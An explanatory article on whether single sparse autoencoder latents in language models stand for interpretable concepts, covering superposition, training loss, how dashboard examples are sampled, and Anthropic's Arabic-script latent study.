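# Do single sparse autoencoder latents in language models stand for interpretable concepts?

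## What a latent is, and what it would mean for one to match a concept

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity using a few active units out of a very large set. These units are called latents, though many papers call them "features". Researchers often name a latent after a concept, meaning a property of text that a person can state or recognise, such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's outputs by the computations inside it. It became popular in 2023 and is still widely used. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) supplied autoencoders for every layer of the company's open Gemma 3 models, and the announcement highlighted a latent that "seems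 to represent online scams and fraudulent emails". Whether such a name is justified depends on what researchers mean by it and on how latents form.

### Neurons that respond to several things

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and passes it to the next layer. In seven recent models from Alibaba's Qwen family, this vector has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries (Qwen team, *Qwen-Scope*, 2026). In some parts of a network, each entry is the output of a single neuron, so the obvious way to interpret the vector is one neuron at a time.

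Matching individual neurons to single concepts mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

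The usual explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network stores each property of its input as a direction, a fixed pattern across all the entries of a vector, and it stores more properties than the vector has entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the geometry. A space of n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with n. Using these directions causes interference, which means that when one property is present, others look slightly present too. If most properties are absent most of the time, few are present together, so the interference stays small and the network can filter it out.

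Elhage's team showed this in a very small network that had to compress five artificial properties into two numbers and then recover them. When the properties were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition that the properties active at any moment must be far fewer than the neurons, and the neurons far fewer than the properties in total. These results are well established for toy networks, but for real ones, Elhage's team wrote, "it's very unclear what to generalize".

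Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered a model with one on-or-off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even without superposition.

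The properties a network stores may also not be ones a person would recognise. Elhage and colleagues decided against defining them as human-understandable concepts, since a network that predicts protein structure might well rely on chemistry that nobody yet understands. They loosely defined them instead as properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. A latent could therefore match a real property in the model without matching any concept that people understand.

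### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo the packing by recovering thousands of strengths from a few hundred numbers. This is generally impossible because there are more unknowns than equations, but it becomes possible when nearly all the strengths are zero, as the autoencoder's design assumes.

Let x be an activation vector with n entries, and let the autoencoder have m latents, usually with m much larger than n. The encoder computes a strength for every latent:

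z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

E is a matrix with one row of weights per latent, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The decoder then builds an approximation of x from the latents that are still on:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, the thing it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over millions or billions of activation vectors:

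L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The squared distance is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight.

In a made-up example with four latents, x = (1, 1.2, 1.6), b is zero, every entry of c is −0.2, and each row of E equals the matching decoder direction.

| Latent | Decoder direction | Overlap with x | Strength after offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.8 |
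| 2 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 4 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.16 | 0 |

Two latents are on. Latent 4 overlaps slightly with x only because its direction partly aligns with latent 3's. The offset removes this interference. The reconstruction is 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.8 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, 1.08, 1.44). Its squared distance from x is 0.08. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26, so the loss is 0.08 + 0.26 = 0.34.

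Designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiplied each strength in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, because otherwise training can lower the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a TopK design, which keeps the k largest strengths, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone.

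An autoencoder's latents together form its dictionary, and the number of latents is the dictionary's width. Bricken's team trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao's team reached 16 million on GPT-4. The 2026 *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries are narrower, at roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents, but they cover every layer of each model. L0, the average number of latents active on one token, stayed below 300 in all three Claude dictionaries and is fixed at 50 or 100 in *Qwen-Scope*.

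Researchers call a latent dead if it never fires, or never fires in some large sample of text. Templeton's team counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. They found that 2 per cent of latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest, which left about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent dead without countermeasures, and with them reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary. The Qwen team reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of its dictionaries.

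### What the loss leaves out

The loss does not measure whether a latent has a meaning. In the worked example, the 0.34 would be the same whether latent 1 fired only on Arabic script or also on cake recipes and tax law. Templeton's team called its training objective "only a proxy for what we really are interested in", which was interpretability. A person or another language model names the latent later, after reading texts on which it fires, and the name depends a good deal on which texts are chosen.

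Low training loss is a plausible proxy for interpretability. The properties that researchers had already identified inside networks tended to be rare, which is what a sparsity penalty favors, and Templeton's team found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents. But many different dictionaries can reach a similar loss, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, and at most one of them can be the intended one. Gao's team noted that, in the extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly and still be uninformative, because it would just have a latent for every possible vector.

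Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an autoencoder that reconstructs its inputs well has also learned the right directions. They built artificial activation vectors with 100 entries, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, some common and many rare. Then they trained four autoencoder designs, each with 3,200 latents, one for each direction. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the vectors, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all from among the most frequent. In an easier version, with every direction equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none, despite respectable reconstruction scores. These percentages do not carry over to language models, because the vectors were built from random directions.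 They do show that an autoencoder can reconstruct its inputs well with either a nearly correct dictionary or a badly wrong one, so the loss is not enough to tell which it has learned.

Interpretability therefore needs its own tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies and grades the kinds of evidence they use. It classes a label as weak if it rests only on selected activating examples. The label is stronger if it predicts where the latent will fire in unseen texts, and stronger still if it holds up on near misses chosen to disprove it.

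### Five claims in one label

To call a unit "the X latent" can mean any of these:

1. It fires only on X. The share of its firings on which X is present is its specificity.
2. It fires on all X. The share of texts containing X on which it fires is its sensitivity.
3. It is the only latent for X.
4. It affects the model's output as X should.
5. It reflects something the model learned, and not just a regularity of the text or an accident of the autoencoder.

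Bricken's team used similar criteria for the latents it studied in detail: specificity, sensitivity, an appropriate effect on the output, no equivalent single neuron, and a close counterpart in a second model. The team did not require uniqueness and acknowledged that several latents usually share a context.

A latent's own examples can support specificity but not sensitivity, because they leave out the texts it missed. To measure sensitivity, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that set off a latent, asked for ten new ones of the same kind, and counted how many of those also set it off. This measures sensitivity relative to the examples, not to a named concept. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B, they looked at 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard automated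 test of interpretability. Of these, 82 (only about 6 per cent) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't explain these failures, since human judges found 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to set off the latent indistinguishable from the originals, against 83 per cent for real examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries got wider, which is a larger worry than these few latents.

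The opposite mismatch also occurs. Gao's team used a program to describe latents by token patterns with wildcards, and scored each pattern on precision and recall. Their "precision" is the share of a pattern's matches on which the latent fires, which the list above calls sensitivity. Their "recall" corresponds to specificity. One latent had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so it fired nearly every time the pattern appeared, but 44 per cent of its firings were on text that didn't match the pattern.

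Whether a concept has only one latent depends on the whole dictionary. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, split the one-to-one ideal into two demands, one concept per latent and one latent per concept. Only the first concerns monosemanticity, since every latent in a dictionary could stand for a single concept while forty of them stand for the same one. They also note that width has to suit the number of concepts the layer holds. A dictionary that is too narrow must leave concepts out or merge them, and one that is too wide must have dead latents or duplicates. Nobody knows the right number for a real model. What counts as a duplicate also depends on how finely one distinguishes concepts. A dictionary in Bricken's study had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in different contexts. Wider dictionaries also replace one latent with several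 narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. Sometimes a narrow latent responds in place of a general one to some of the inputs the general one would otherwise cover, which they call absorption.

Example texts are no evidence of how a latent affects the model's output. A latent "could consistently respond to something, and then have no function", as Templeton's team put it. The standard test is steering, in which researchers set the latent's strength by hand while the model runs and see what changes. If the output changes in the expected way, the decoder direction can produce that effect, but the model may not normally use it to do so. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from 2024 in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using. An edit can also fail to reveal a route that the model does use, because switching off one of two routes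 to the same answer may change nothing.

The claim that a latent reflects something the model learned is the easiest to forget. Activation vectors reflect both the statistics of the text and the model's processing of it, so an autoencoder might pick up patterns that were already in the text. Bricken's team argued that the autoencoder gets no information from the later part of the network, so if a latent has a sensible effect there, the model must be responsible. They also argued that similar latents appear in a second model, but this is weaker evidence of learning because both models were trained on the same text. A more direct check is to run the method on a network that has learned nothing.

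A latent can satisfy one of the five claims and fail another, and the best-known cases test different ones. The study of the Arabic-script latent tests the most claims. The argument for the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude rests on specificity and steering. The first-letter latents mainly test sensitivity, the Einstein latent tests uniqueness, and the experiments with untrained networks and random directions bear on what was learned.

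### Some latents, or most of them

All five claims concern one latent at a time, and a handful of good examples cannot settle how many latents satisfy them. Bricken's team called its detailed cases an "existence proof" and "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", then tested ordinary latents separately. Templeton's team likewise said that its four opening examples, two from the dictionary of 1 million latents and two from the dictionary of 34 million, showed only that interpretable latents exist.

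To support the claim that most latents are interpretable, researchers need a random sample, and they need to say what they sampled from, because they may exclude many latents. Bricken's team set aside 168 dead latents and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million, together 11 per cent of a dictionary of 4,096. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 latents at random but kept only 2,061, because the rest fired too rarely or stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut short. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler latents. A finding that most latents are interpretable can therefore apply to only about a fifth of the dictionary. Counting latents also gives one that fires once in 100,000 tokens the same weight as one that fires in every sentence.

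## How latents and their example texts are chosen for display

Researchers usually inspect a latent on a dashboard, a web page that shows statistics about the latent and some of the texts on which it fires. Bricken's team published an influential dashboard in 2023, and Callum McDougall reproduced its design in a free software library, sae-vis. In replies to the *sae-vis announcement post* (2024), people from Google DeepMind and the website Neuronpedia wrote that they were already using sae-vis. A later tool, *SAEDashboard*, extends the library. As a result, latents from different laboratories often appear in similar layouts.

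### What the page for a latent contains

Neuronpedia is a public site for looking up latents from openly available models. Its search covers 50 million latents and similar vectors. The site's user guide, *SAE Features*, describes each latent as a "thing that the model knows", which is a stronger claim than the page can support.

A typical page has four main parts. The written label is at the top. The example texts are short passages, with a colour on each token that deepens as the latent fires more strongly. A histogram shows how often the latent fires at each strength, and the density is given beside it as the share of all tokens on which the latent fires at all. Two lists show the promoted tokens, which the latent makes more likely to come next, and the tokens it makes less likely.

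To find the promoted tokens, the software multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the weights that turn the model's final activation vector into a score for each possible next token. In a model with many layers, this is an approximation because it ignores the later layers. The promoted tokens reflect the latent's effect on the output, so they need not resemble the text that activates it. For example, one latent on Neuronpedia has the label "documentation links and related topics". It promotes "Introduction", "Installation" and "Concepts", which often follow such a link, and makes the word "documentation" less likely.

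Sometimes the promoted tokens cast doubt on the label. Neuronpedia's label for one latent from layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B describes terms related to "density", but the latent's ten most promoted tokens include four variants of "den", along with "Denison" and "denial". Of these ten, only "densities", and perhaps "Dens", have much to do with density. The latent might respond to the word "density" and promote anything that starts with the same letters, or it might respond to the letters themselves, in which case the label is too narrow. Neuronpedia lets people test any latent on their own text, so a user could begin to find out by entering a sentence about Denison University.

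A language model has usually written the label from the example texts, so the label is not independent support for them. According to the guide, Neuronpedia showed the top activations for many latents to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and asked for an explanation. One of the site's newer methods gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten tokens the latent most promotes. If a label fits the top examples, that mostly means the labelling model described them accurately.

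Top examples can also look incoherent, though a reader can at least see this kind of failure. One label on Neuronpedia, for a unit in a transcoder (a close relative of the sparse autoencoder), consists of the labelling model's unfinished reasoning, including the line "Let's look for commonalities." The tokens it was given included "Lookout", "something", "locked" and "time".

A model that labels latents may treat the markup added to example texts as part of the texts themselves. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to describe 36,864 latents of a small model, SmolLM2, from the 16 strongest contexts for each. Their prompt put double angle brackets around the token on which the latent fired. Several of the resulting labels mention those brackets, and one describes command words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup".

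### Which latents get shown

For any published example, someone has picked the latent, and a person or software has picked the texts. Picking the texts that best fit a latent's name makes the latent look clearer than it is, and picking the clearest latents does the same for the whole dictionary, even if every latent shown is accurately named.

The choice of which latents to display matters more as dictionaries grow. If only 5 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of a million were clear, there would still be 50,000 clear ones, and a paper could print a hundred of them without showing a doubtful case. Readers can therefore learn very little about the other latents in the dictionary from a gallery of clear ones, however long it is.

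Ten latents drawn at random can be better evidence about a dictionary than a thousand deliberately chosen ones. If half of a dictionary's latents were clear, ten random draws would all be clear about once in a thousand attempts. If 5 per cent were clear, this would almost never happen. For this reason, the viewer that Bricken's team published can sort latents at random. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had picked their opening examples for their straightforward interpretations.

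Some selection is simply practical, because nobody can read through a million latents. Marcílio-Jr and Eler describe the usual shortcuts: researchers rank latents by how often, how selectively or how strongly they fire, or look for neighbours of a latent they already know. They propose instead a map that places latents with similar labels close together, so that a user can zoom in from broad themes to single latents. Unlike the shortcuts, the map covers the whole set, but because it groups latents by their labels, any mistake in a label also puts the latent in the wrong place.

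Searching by label has the same weakness. A label search for "deception" returns latents that a language model described in similar words after reading a few of the texts on which they fired most strongly. A latent that fires on deception but has a vague label may not appear. Neuronpedia can also run a user's own text through a model and list the latents that respond most. This search avoids the labels, but its results depend on the text the user chooses.

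### Which texts get shown

Once someone has picked a latent, there may be thousands of firings to choose from. There are five common ways to draw a sample:

- Top examples: take the strongest firings, often the top 10 or 20.
- Even bands: cut the activation range into bands of equal width and take the same number of firings from each.
- Quantiles: sort the firings by strength, cut the list into groups of equal size, such as tenths, and take the same number from each.
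- Activation weighting: draw firings at random, with a chance proportional to strength, so that a firing at strength 8 is four times as likely to appear as one at strength 2.
- Uniform sampling: give every firing the same chance.

Even bands and quantiles are easy to confuse because both cover the whole activation range. Quantiles divide the firings into groups of equal size, whereas even bands divide the range into intervals of equal width. Latents usually fire weakly far more often than strongly, so an even band near the maximum may contain a tiny fraction of the firings and still supply as many examples as the band near zero.

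Anthropic's viewers combine several of these rules. Bricken and colleagues warned that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who reads only the top examples. For their own ratings, they sampled from 11 even bands of activation strength. Anthropic's 2024 post *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* explains how the company later collected texts for millions of latents. Its software runs through 100 million tokens, split into many parts, and keeps a set number of each latent's strongest firings and ten times as many random ones. Whether a reader sees the random firings depends on the layout. Templeton's team printed examples from the top 20 in its paper and put a larger random sample behind a link.

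A hypothetical example shows how much the sampling rule can matter. A latent fires 10,000 times in a large collection of text, with a maximum strength of 10, and someone has checked whether the concept in its label is present at each firing.

| Strength | Firings | With the concept | Share | Mid-band strength | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | 50 | 50 | 100% | 9 | 450 |
| 5 to 8 | 450 | 405 | 90% | 6.5 | 2,925 |
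| 2 to 5 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 50% | 3.5 | 8,750 |
| Below 2 | 7,000 | 1,050 | 15% | 1 | 7,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,755 | 28% | | 19,125 |

The top 20 firings all come from the highest band, so their specificity is 100 per cent. Averaging over the bands gives (100 + 90 + 50 + 15) ÷ 4, or about 64 per cent. (The bands here are only roughly equal in width. Allowing for their exact widths would give 65.)

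Activation weighting counts each band in proportion to its total activation, estimated here as the number of firings times the mid-band strength. The concept accounts for 450 + 2,632.5 + 4,375 + 1,050 = 8,507.5 of the total activation of 19,125, or about 44 per cent. Under uniform sampling, it accounts for 2,755 of 10,000 firings, or about 28 per cent.

| Sampling rule | Specificity | Question it answers |
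|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 100% | Is the concept present when the latent fires at its strongest? |
| Even bands | about 64% | How well does the label hold across the activation range, if every strength counts equally? |
| Activation weighting | about 44% | How much of the latent's total activity falls on the concept? |
| Uniform sampling | about 28% | When the latent fires, how likely is the concept to be present? |

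Sampling by quantile gives the same overall average as uniform sampling, because every group is the same size, but it also shows at which firing strengths the label becomes unreliable. If the share of firings that fit the label is constant within each band, the label fits about 70 per cent of the strongest tenth of this latent's firings, 50 per cent of the next two tenths, and 15 per cent of the remaining seven. The median firing is in the lowest band, where the label is usually wrong.

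All these figures are correct, but each can mislead when used for the wrong question. An engineer who wants an alarm to go off whenever the latent is on needs the uniform figure, which means 72 per cent of the alarms would be false. Someone who wants to know what the latent represents at full strength can reasonably use the top examples.

The latent carries a lot of information about the concept, even though the concept is present on only 28 per cent of the tokens where the latent fires. If the concept is present on one token in a thousand overall, it is about 280 times as common where the latent fires, and 150 times as common even in the weakest band. But a bare label suggests that the concept is present whenever the latent is on, and here it usually isn't.

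*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, compares naming a latent after its most extreme examples to calling water "the drowning liquid". It suggests that Anthropic's viewer show the share of firings beside each band, which would be a simple remedy. For the invented latent, the examples above strength 8 would then carry the note "0.5% of firings".

### Where the texts come from

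All of these rules sample from one body of text, and a different body of text can suggest a different label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) reported this problem for neurons in the language model BERT, before sparse autoencoders became popular. The sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron would suggest a single, simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another.

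The neuron encoded something far more complex than either concept. The same illusion arose for linear combinations of several neurons' activity. A researcher with only one of the datasets could have been confident in a label and seen no sign that it was incomplete.

Bolukbasi's team traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activation vectors. If sentences with related meanings lie close together, the sentences furthest along a direction are often neighbours, so they share a theme whether or not the direction itself stands for it. The other cause is that a common dataset covers only a narrow range of the sentences possible in English. The sentences furthest along the same direction might be about sports results in an encyclopedia and quarrels between characters in a collection of novels.

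The findings concern neurons and combinations of neurons in an old model, and they may not carry over fully to latents. Training pushes an autoencoder towards directions that are rarely active, which may be less prone to the problem. Still, a coherent set of top examples is weaker evidence than it looks, since a neuron with no single, simple meaning can produce one.

The text from which examples are drawn also varies from page to page. For the "density" latent, Neuronpedia used 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens in total, from a text collection called the Pile. For a latent in another dictionary, it used 24,576 passages of the same length, about 3.1 million tokens, from a different collection, SlimPajama. Both samples are far smaller than the 100 million tokens in Anthropic's pipeline. A latent that fires once in a million tokens would fire only three to five times in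 samples of this size, so its "top examples" would include every time it fired in the sample.

A narrow collection may also lack the texts that activate a latent most strongly. If no text activated the invented latent above strength 5, its top 20 examples would come from the band where the concept is present half the time. Readers might then give it a broader label, or none. So the same latent could look monosemantic on one site and muddled on another, even if neither display contains an error.

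### A parody by people who build dashboards

The choices that remain after the software has sampled are harder to quantify. A 2024 April Fools' post, *A Selection of Randomly Selected SAE Features*, is a good guide to them because its authors knew the tools well. The day before, the *sae-vis announcement post* had named one of them, Joseph Bloom, as a contact for the software.

The post presents a supposedly random handful of latents, all of them remarkable, with a note that the findings are "clearly highly researcher-independent". Much of the humor comes from how closely the steps resemble what careful people do.

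One latent fires at only four different strengths. Assigning a Morse code symbol to each strength and decoding the sequence gives "let me out of the box", repeatedly. There was no basis in the data for choosing Morse code. A researcher with enough freedom in how to interpret the numbers can find a message in many patterns, and readers don't see the interpretations that failed.

Another latent fires on DNA, but its exact meaning is unclear. The authors widen the window of text around each firing, begin to see a pattern, widen the window again, and claim that the latent responds to DNA from Japanese variants of the brown rat. Designers of real dashboards also have to choose the length of this window. Bricken and colleagues showed four tokens on each side of a firing, which is enough for a latent about a single word but may cut off the text that activates a latent about a document's topic. A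 wider window can reveal the right concept, but the extra text also makes it easier for the reader to find a wrong one.

The parody is sharpest about counterexamples. One latent appears to fire on events that *The Simpsons* predicted, but one of its examples describes contact with aliens in 2025, which the series had not predicted and which had not happened when the post came out. The parody keeps the label anyway, with a promise to watch the news. It also defends a doubtful label, "perseverance", by noting that GPT-4 agreed with it. If GPT-4 read only the same top examples, its agreement would not show whether the label fits the rest of the activation range.

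Three more latents fire, respectively, on criticism of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good by the most effective means), on criticism of that criticism, and on criticism of the second criticism. The joke is about splitting, which does produce families of very narrow latents, and about how easily a reader can refine a label until it fits the few texts on the screen. A more specific label sounds more impressive, but more firings outside the sample are likely to contradict it.

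The post is satire, so it cannot show how often researchers make such mistakes. In each joke, someone labels the latent after seeing the examples and never uses the label to predict anything. The rat label could have been tested by running the latent on rat DNA that was not on the page, and on mouse DNA.

### The case for top examples

Researchers still use top examples despite these warnings, mainly because strong firings have the largest effect on the model. A firing at strength 8 moves the reconstruction eight times as far along the latent's decoder direction as a firing at strength 1. In the one-layer model that Bricken's team studied, this difference carries over almost directly to the next-token scores, apart from a rescaling step. A researcher who can interpret only one part of the activation range correctly should therefore prioritize the strong end.

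Weak firings may also be partly noise. Templeton and colleagues expected very weak ones not to mean much. They had seen that rounding them down to zero could improve specificity without adding much reconstruction error. If these firings contribute little to reconstruction, a label can ignore them without leaving out much.

Showing the top firings also makes a latent's concept easier to spot. A uniform sample of 20 firings from the invented latent would contain, on average, 14 from the lowest band, five from the band above it, one from between 5 and 8, and usually none from above 8. Five or six of the 20 texts would contain the concept. Someone who did not already know what to look for could easily miss it and dismiss a useful latent as meaningless. With the top 20, a researcher could form the right hypothesis immediately and then test it on other firings.

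Bricken's team acknowledged, however, that for models with many layers it had only heuristic reasons, not a "watertight argument", to think that stronger firings matter more. The argument from effect size also applies only to single firings, and weak firings can matter more in total because there are so many of them. In the invented latent, firings below strength 5 supply 82 per cent of the total activation, while those above strength 8 supply just over 2 per cent. A label that fits only the strongest firings therefore leaves out most of what the latent contributes to the reconstruction.

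The model may also use weak firings for something else. In the discussion under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one commenter agreed that strength matters and preferred to weight firings by activation. They added that if a latent fits its label only at high strengths, switching it off could damage unrelated abilities that depend on its weaker firings. A concept such as deception might be represented by several latents firing weakly together, none with "deception" in its label. Top examples would not show this, because none of those latents would be near its maximum.

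One reply in the discussion suggests treating a latent as off below about half its maximum strength. For the invented latent, that means ignoring every firing below 5. Of the 500 firings left, 455 are on tokens with the concept, so specificity rises from 28 to 91 per cent. But the latent originally fired on 2,755 tokens with the concept, and the cutoff removes 2,300 of those firings, or 83 per cent. Anyone who uses the label therefore needs to know the cutoff too.

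## An Arabic-script latent and a blinded rating of ordinary latents

The case for interpretable latents began with a study that Bricken and colleagues published in October 2023. They tested a few hand-picked latents in detail, then rated a random sample across each latent's whole activation range.

It used a very small transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens. A second model, trained on the same text from different random starting weights, served as a comparison. Most of the analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 latents for the first model, A. A latent's code gives its model, dictionary and number, so A/1/3450 is latent 3450 in dictionary 1 of model A.

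In a one-layer model, a latent's effect on the next-token scores is easy to calculate. The team acknowledged that this simple structure also makes single directions more likely to have clear meanings, so the results may not carry over to deeper models.

The team studied four latents most closely. These latents respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew, and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The team called these cases "cherry-picked". A short program can recognise Arabic letters but not text about fantasy games, the team's example of a harder case.

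### When the Arabic-script latent fires

To measure specificity without reading thousands of texts, the team built a detector that gives a string of text s the score

log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)] = log [P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)]

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, and the score is above zero when s is more likely to be Arabic script than a random piece of text is. The team set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in s belongs to the Arabic alphabet, and to one in ten billion otherwise. Arabic makes up 0.13 per cent of tokens, so the score is about 6.6 in the first case and −16.4 in the second, and the detector is close to a yes-or-no test. Since a latent can respond to earlier tokens as well as the current one, the team scored several stretches of text ending at each token and kept the highest score.

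Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of all tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which A/1/3450 fires. When the latent is barely active, the share is 25 per cent, which is still about 190 times the share in the text overall. It rises to 98 per cent when the latent's strength is above 5. The 81 per cent figure counts every firing equally, so it does not depend on picking out the strongest ones. It may be slightly too low, because the detector classifies a comma in the middle of an Arabic sentence as non-Arabic.

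The latent stands for Arabic script rather than the Arabic language, since it also fires on Farsi and Urdu. The label "Arabic" would be ambiguous, and wrong if read as the language.

Sensitivity is weaker. In a set of random examples, A/1/3450 failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". Another latent, A/1/3134, fired in exactly those places. The model also often reads a single Arabic letter as two tokens, and A/1/3450 typically fires only on the last, while A/1/3399 fires on the first. A/1/3450 is therefore one of several Arabic-script latents, and someone who used it alone to find Arabic text would systematically miss some tokens.

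The team reported a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's strength and the detector over 40 million tokens, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. If the latent were only on or off, its correlation with a rare concept would be close to the square root of the product of specificity and sensitivity. With a specificity of 0.81, the sensitivity would then be 0.74² ÷ 0.81, or about 68 per cent. This is only a rough estimate, because the actual correlation also depends on how strongly the latent fires.

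A parallel study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), found the same pattern in an apostrophe latent. The latent fired mostly on apostrophes, especially when it fired strongly, but it did not fire on all of them. Switching it off mainly made the model less likely to predict "s", which often follows an apostrophe.

The other three latents in Bricken's study show how much such figures depend on the detector.

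| Latent | Correlation with its detector | Correlation with its closest match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The team attributed the low figure for base64 mostly to an overly broad detector, which also responded to hexadecimal strings. These use some of the same characters but have their own latent. The DNA detector was too narrow. It accepted only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT". The team checked random examples where the DNA latent and the detector disagreed, and the latent correctly indicated DNA in all but two.

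That defence is fair for DNA, where anyone can read the disputed texts and judge. But it also makes labels harder to refute, because a researcher can attribute almost any mismatch to errors in the detector.

### What the latent does to the output

Bricken's team tested whether the latent also affects the model's output, starting with the next-token scores. A/1/3450 barely changes the scores of most tokens, but it clearly raises those of a separate group made up of Arabic characters and the fragments the model uses to build them.

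These calculated effects could still mislead, because they might be too small to matter or the latent might fire only where other latents had already made Arabic tokens extremely unlikely. The calculation also simplifies a rescaling step in the model. The team therefore ran the model on real text and subtracted the latent's contribution from the layer's activity, a test called ablation. In one short passage where the latent was active on every token, removing it worsened the prediction of every Arabic token and improved the prediction of a full stop. In the examples shown, the only tokens the latent made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

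The paper's ablation examples come from the latent's strongest firings and from firings about half as strong. They show that the model uses the latent on ordinary Arabic text, but they don't show what the weakest firings do, most of which occur on other text.

In the opposite test, the team gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, a prompt with an obvious continuation, and held the latent at its highest observed strength. The model then produced text that fit the Arabic-script label. This result is more striking than the ablation but is weaker evidence about normal use, because a list of English numerals would not usually activate the latent.

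### Comparison with single neurons and a second model

Bricken's team checked whether the autoencoder had simply found a neuron that already responded to Arabic script. They searched for neurons with Arabic among their 20 top examples and found only one, with a single Arabic text. A neuron could still respond to Arabic more weakly than to its top examples, so the team also looked for the neuron whose activity best tracked the latent's over about 40 million examples. That neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. The latent's decoder direction was also spread over many neurons, 27 of them with weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude.

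The team suggested that languages are likely to share neurons because a passage is rarely in two languages at once. Someone reading the neurons one by one would have been unlikely to notice that the model treats Arabic script separately.

Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic, made a similar check on the latents of an autoencoder he trained on a different one-layer model. In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, he reported that about 4 per cent of the latents were well explained by one neuron and another 4 per cent by two to ten, while the other 92 per cent depended on many. He wrote in a longer post, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, that he had expected many latents to depend on only a few neurons.

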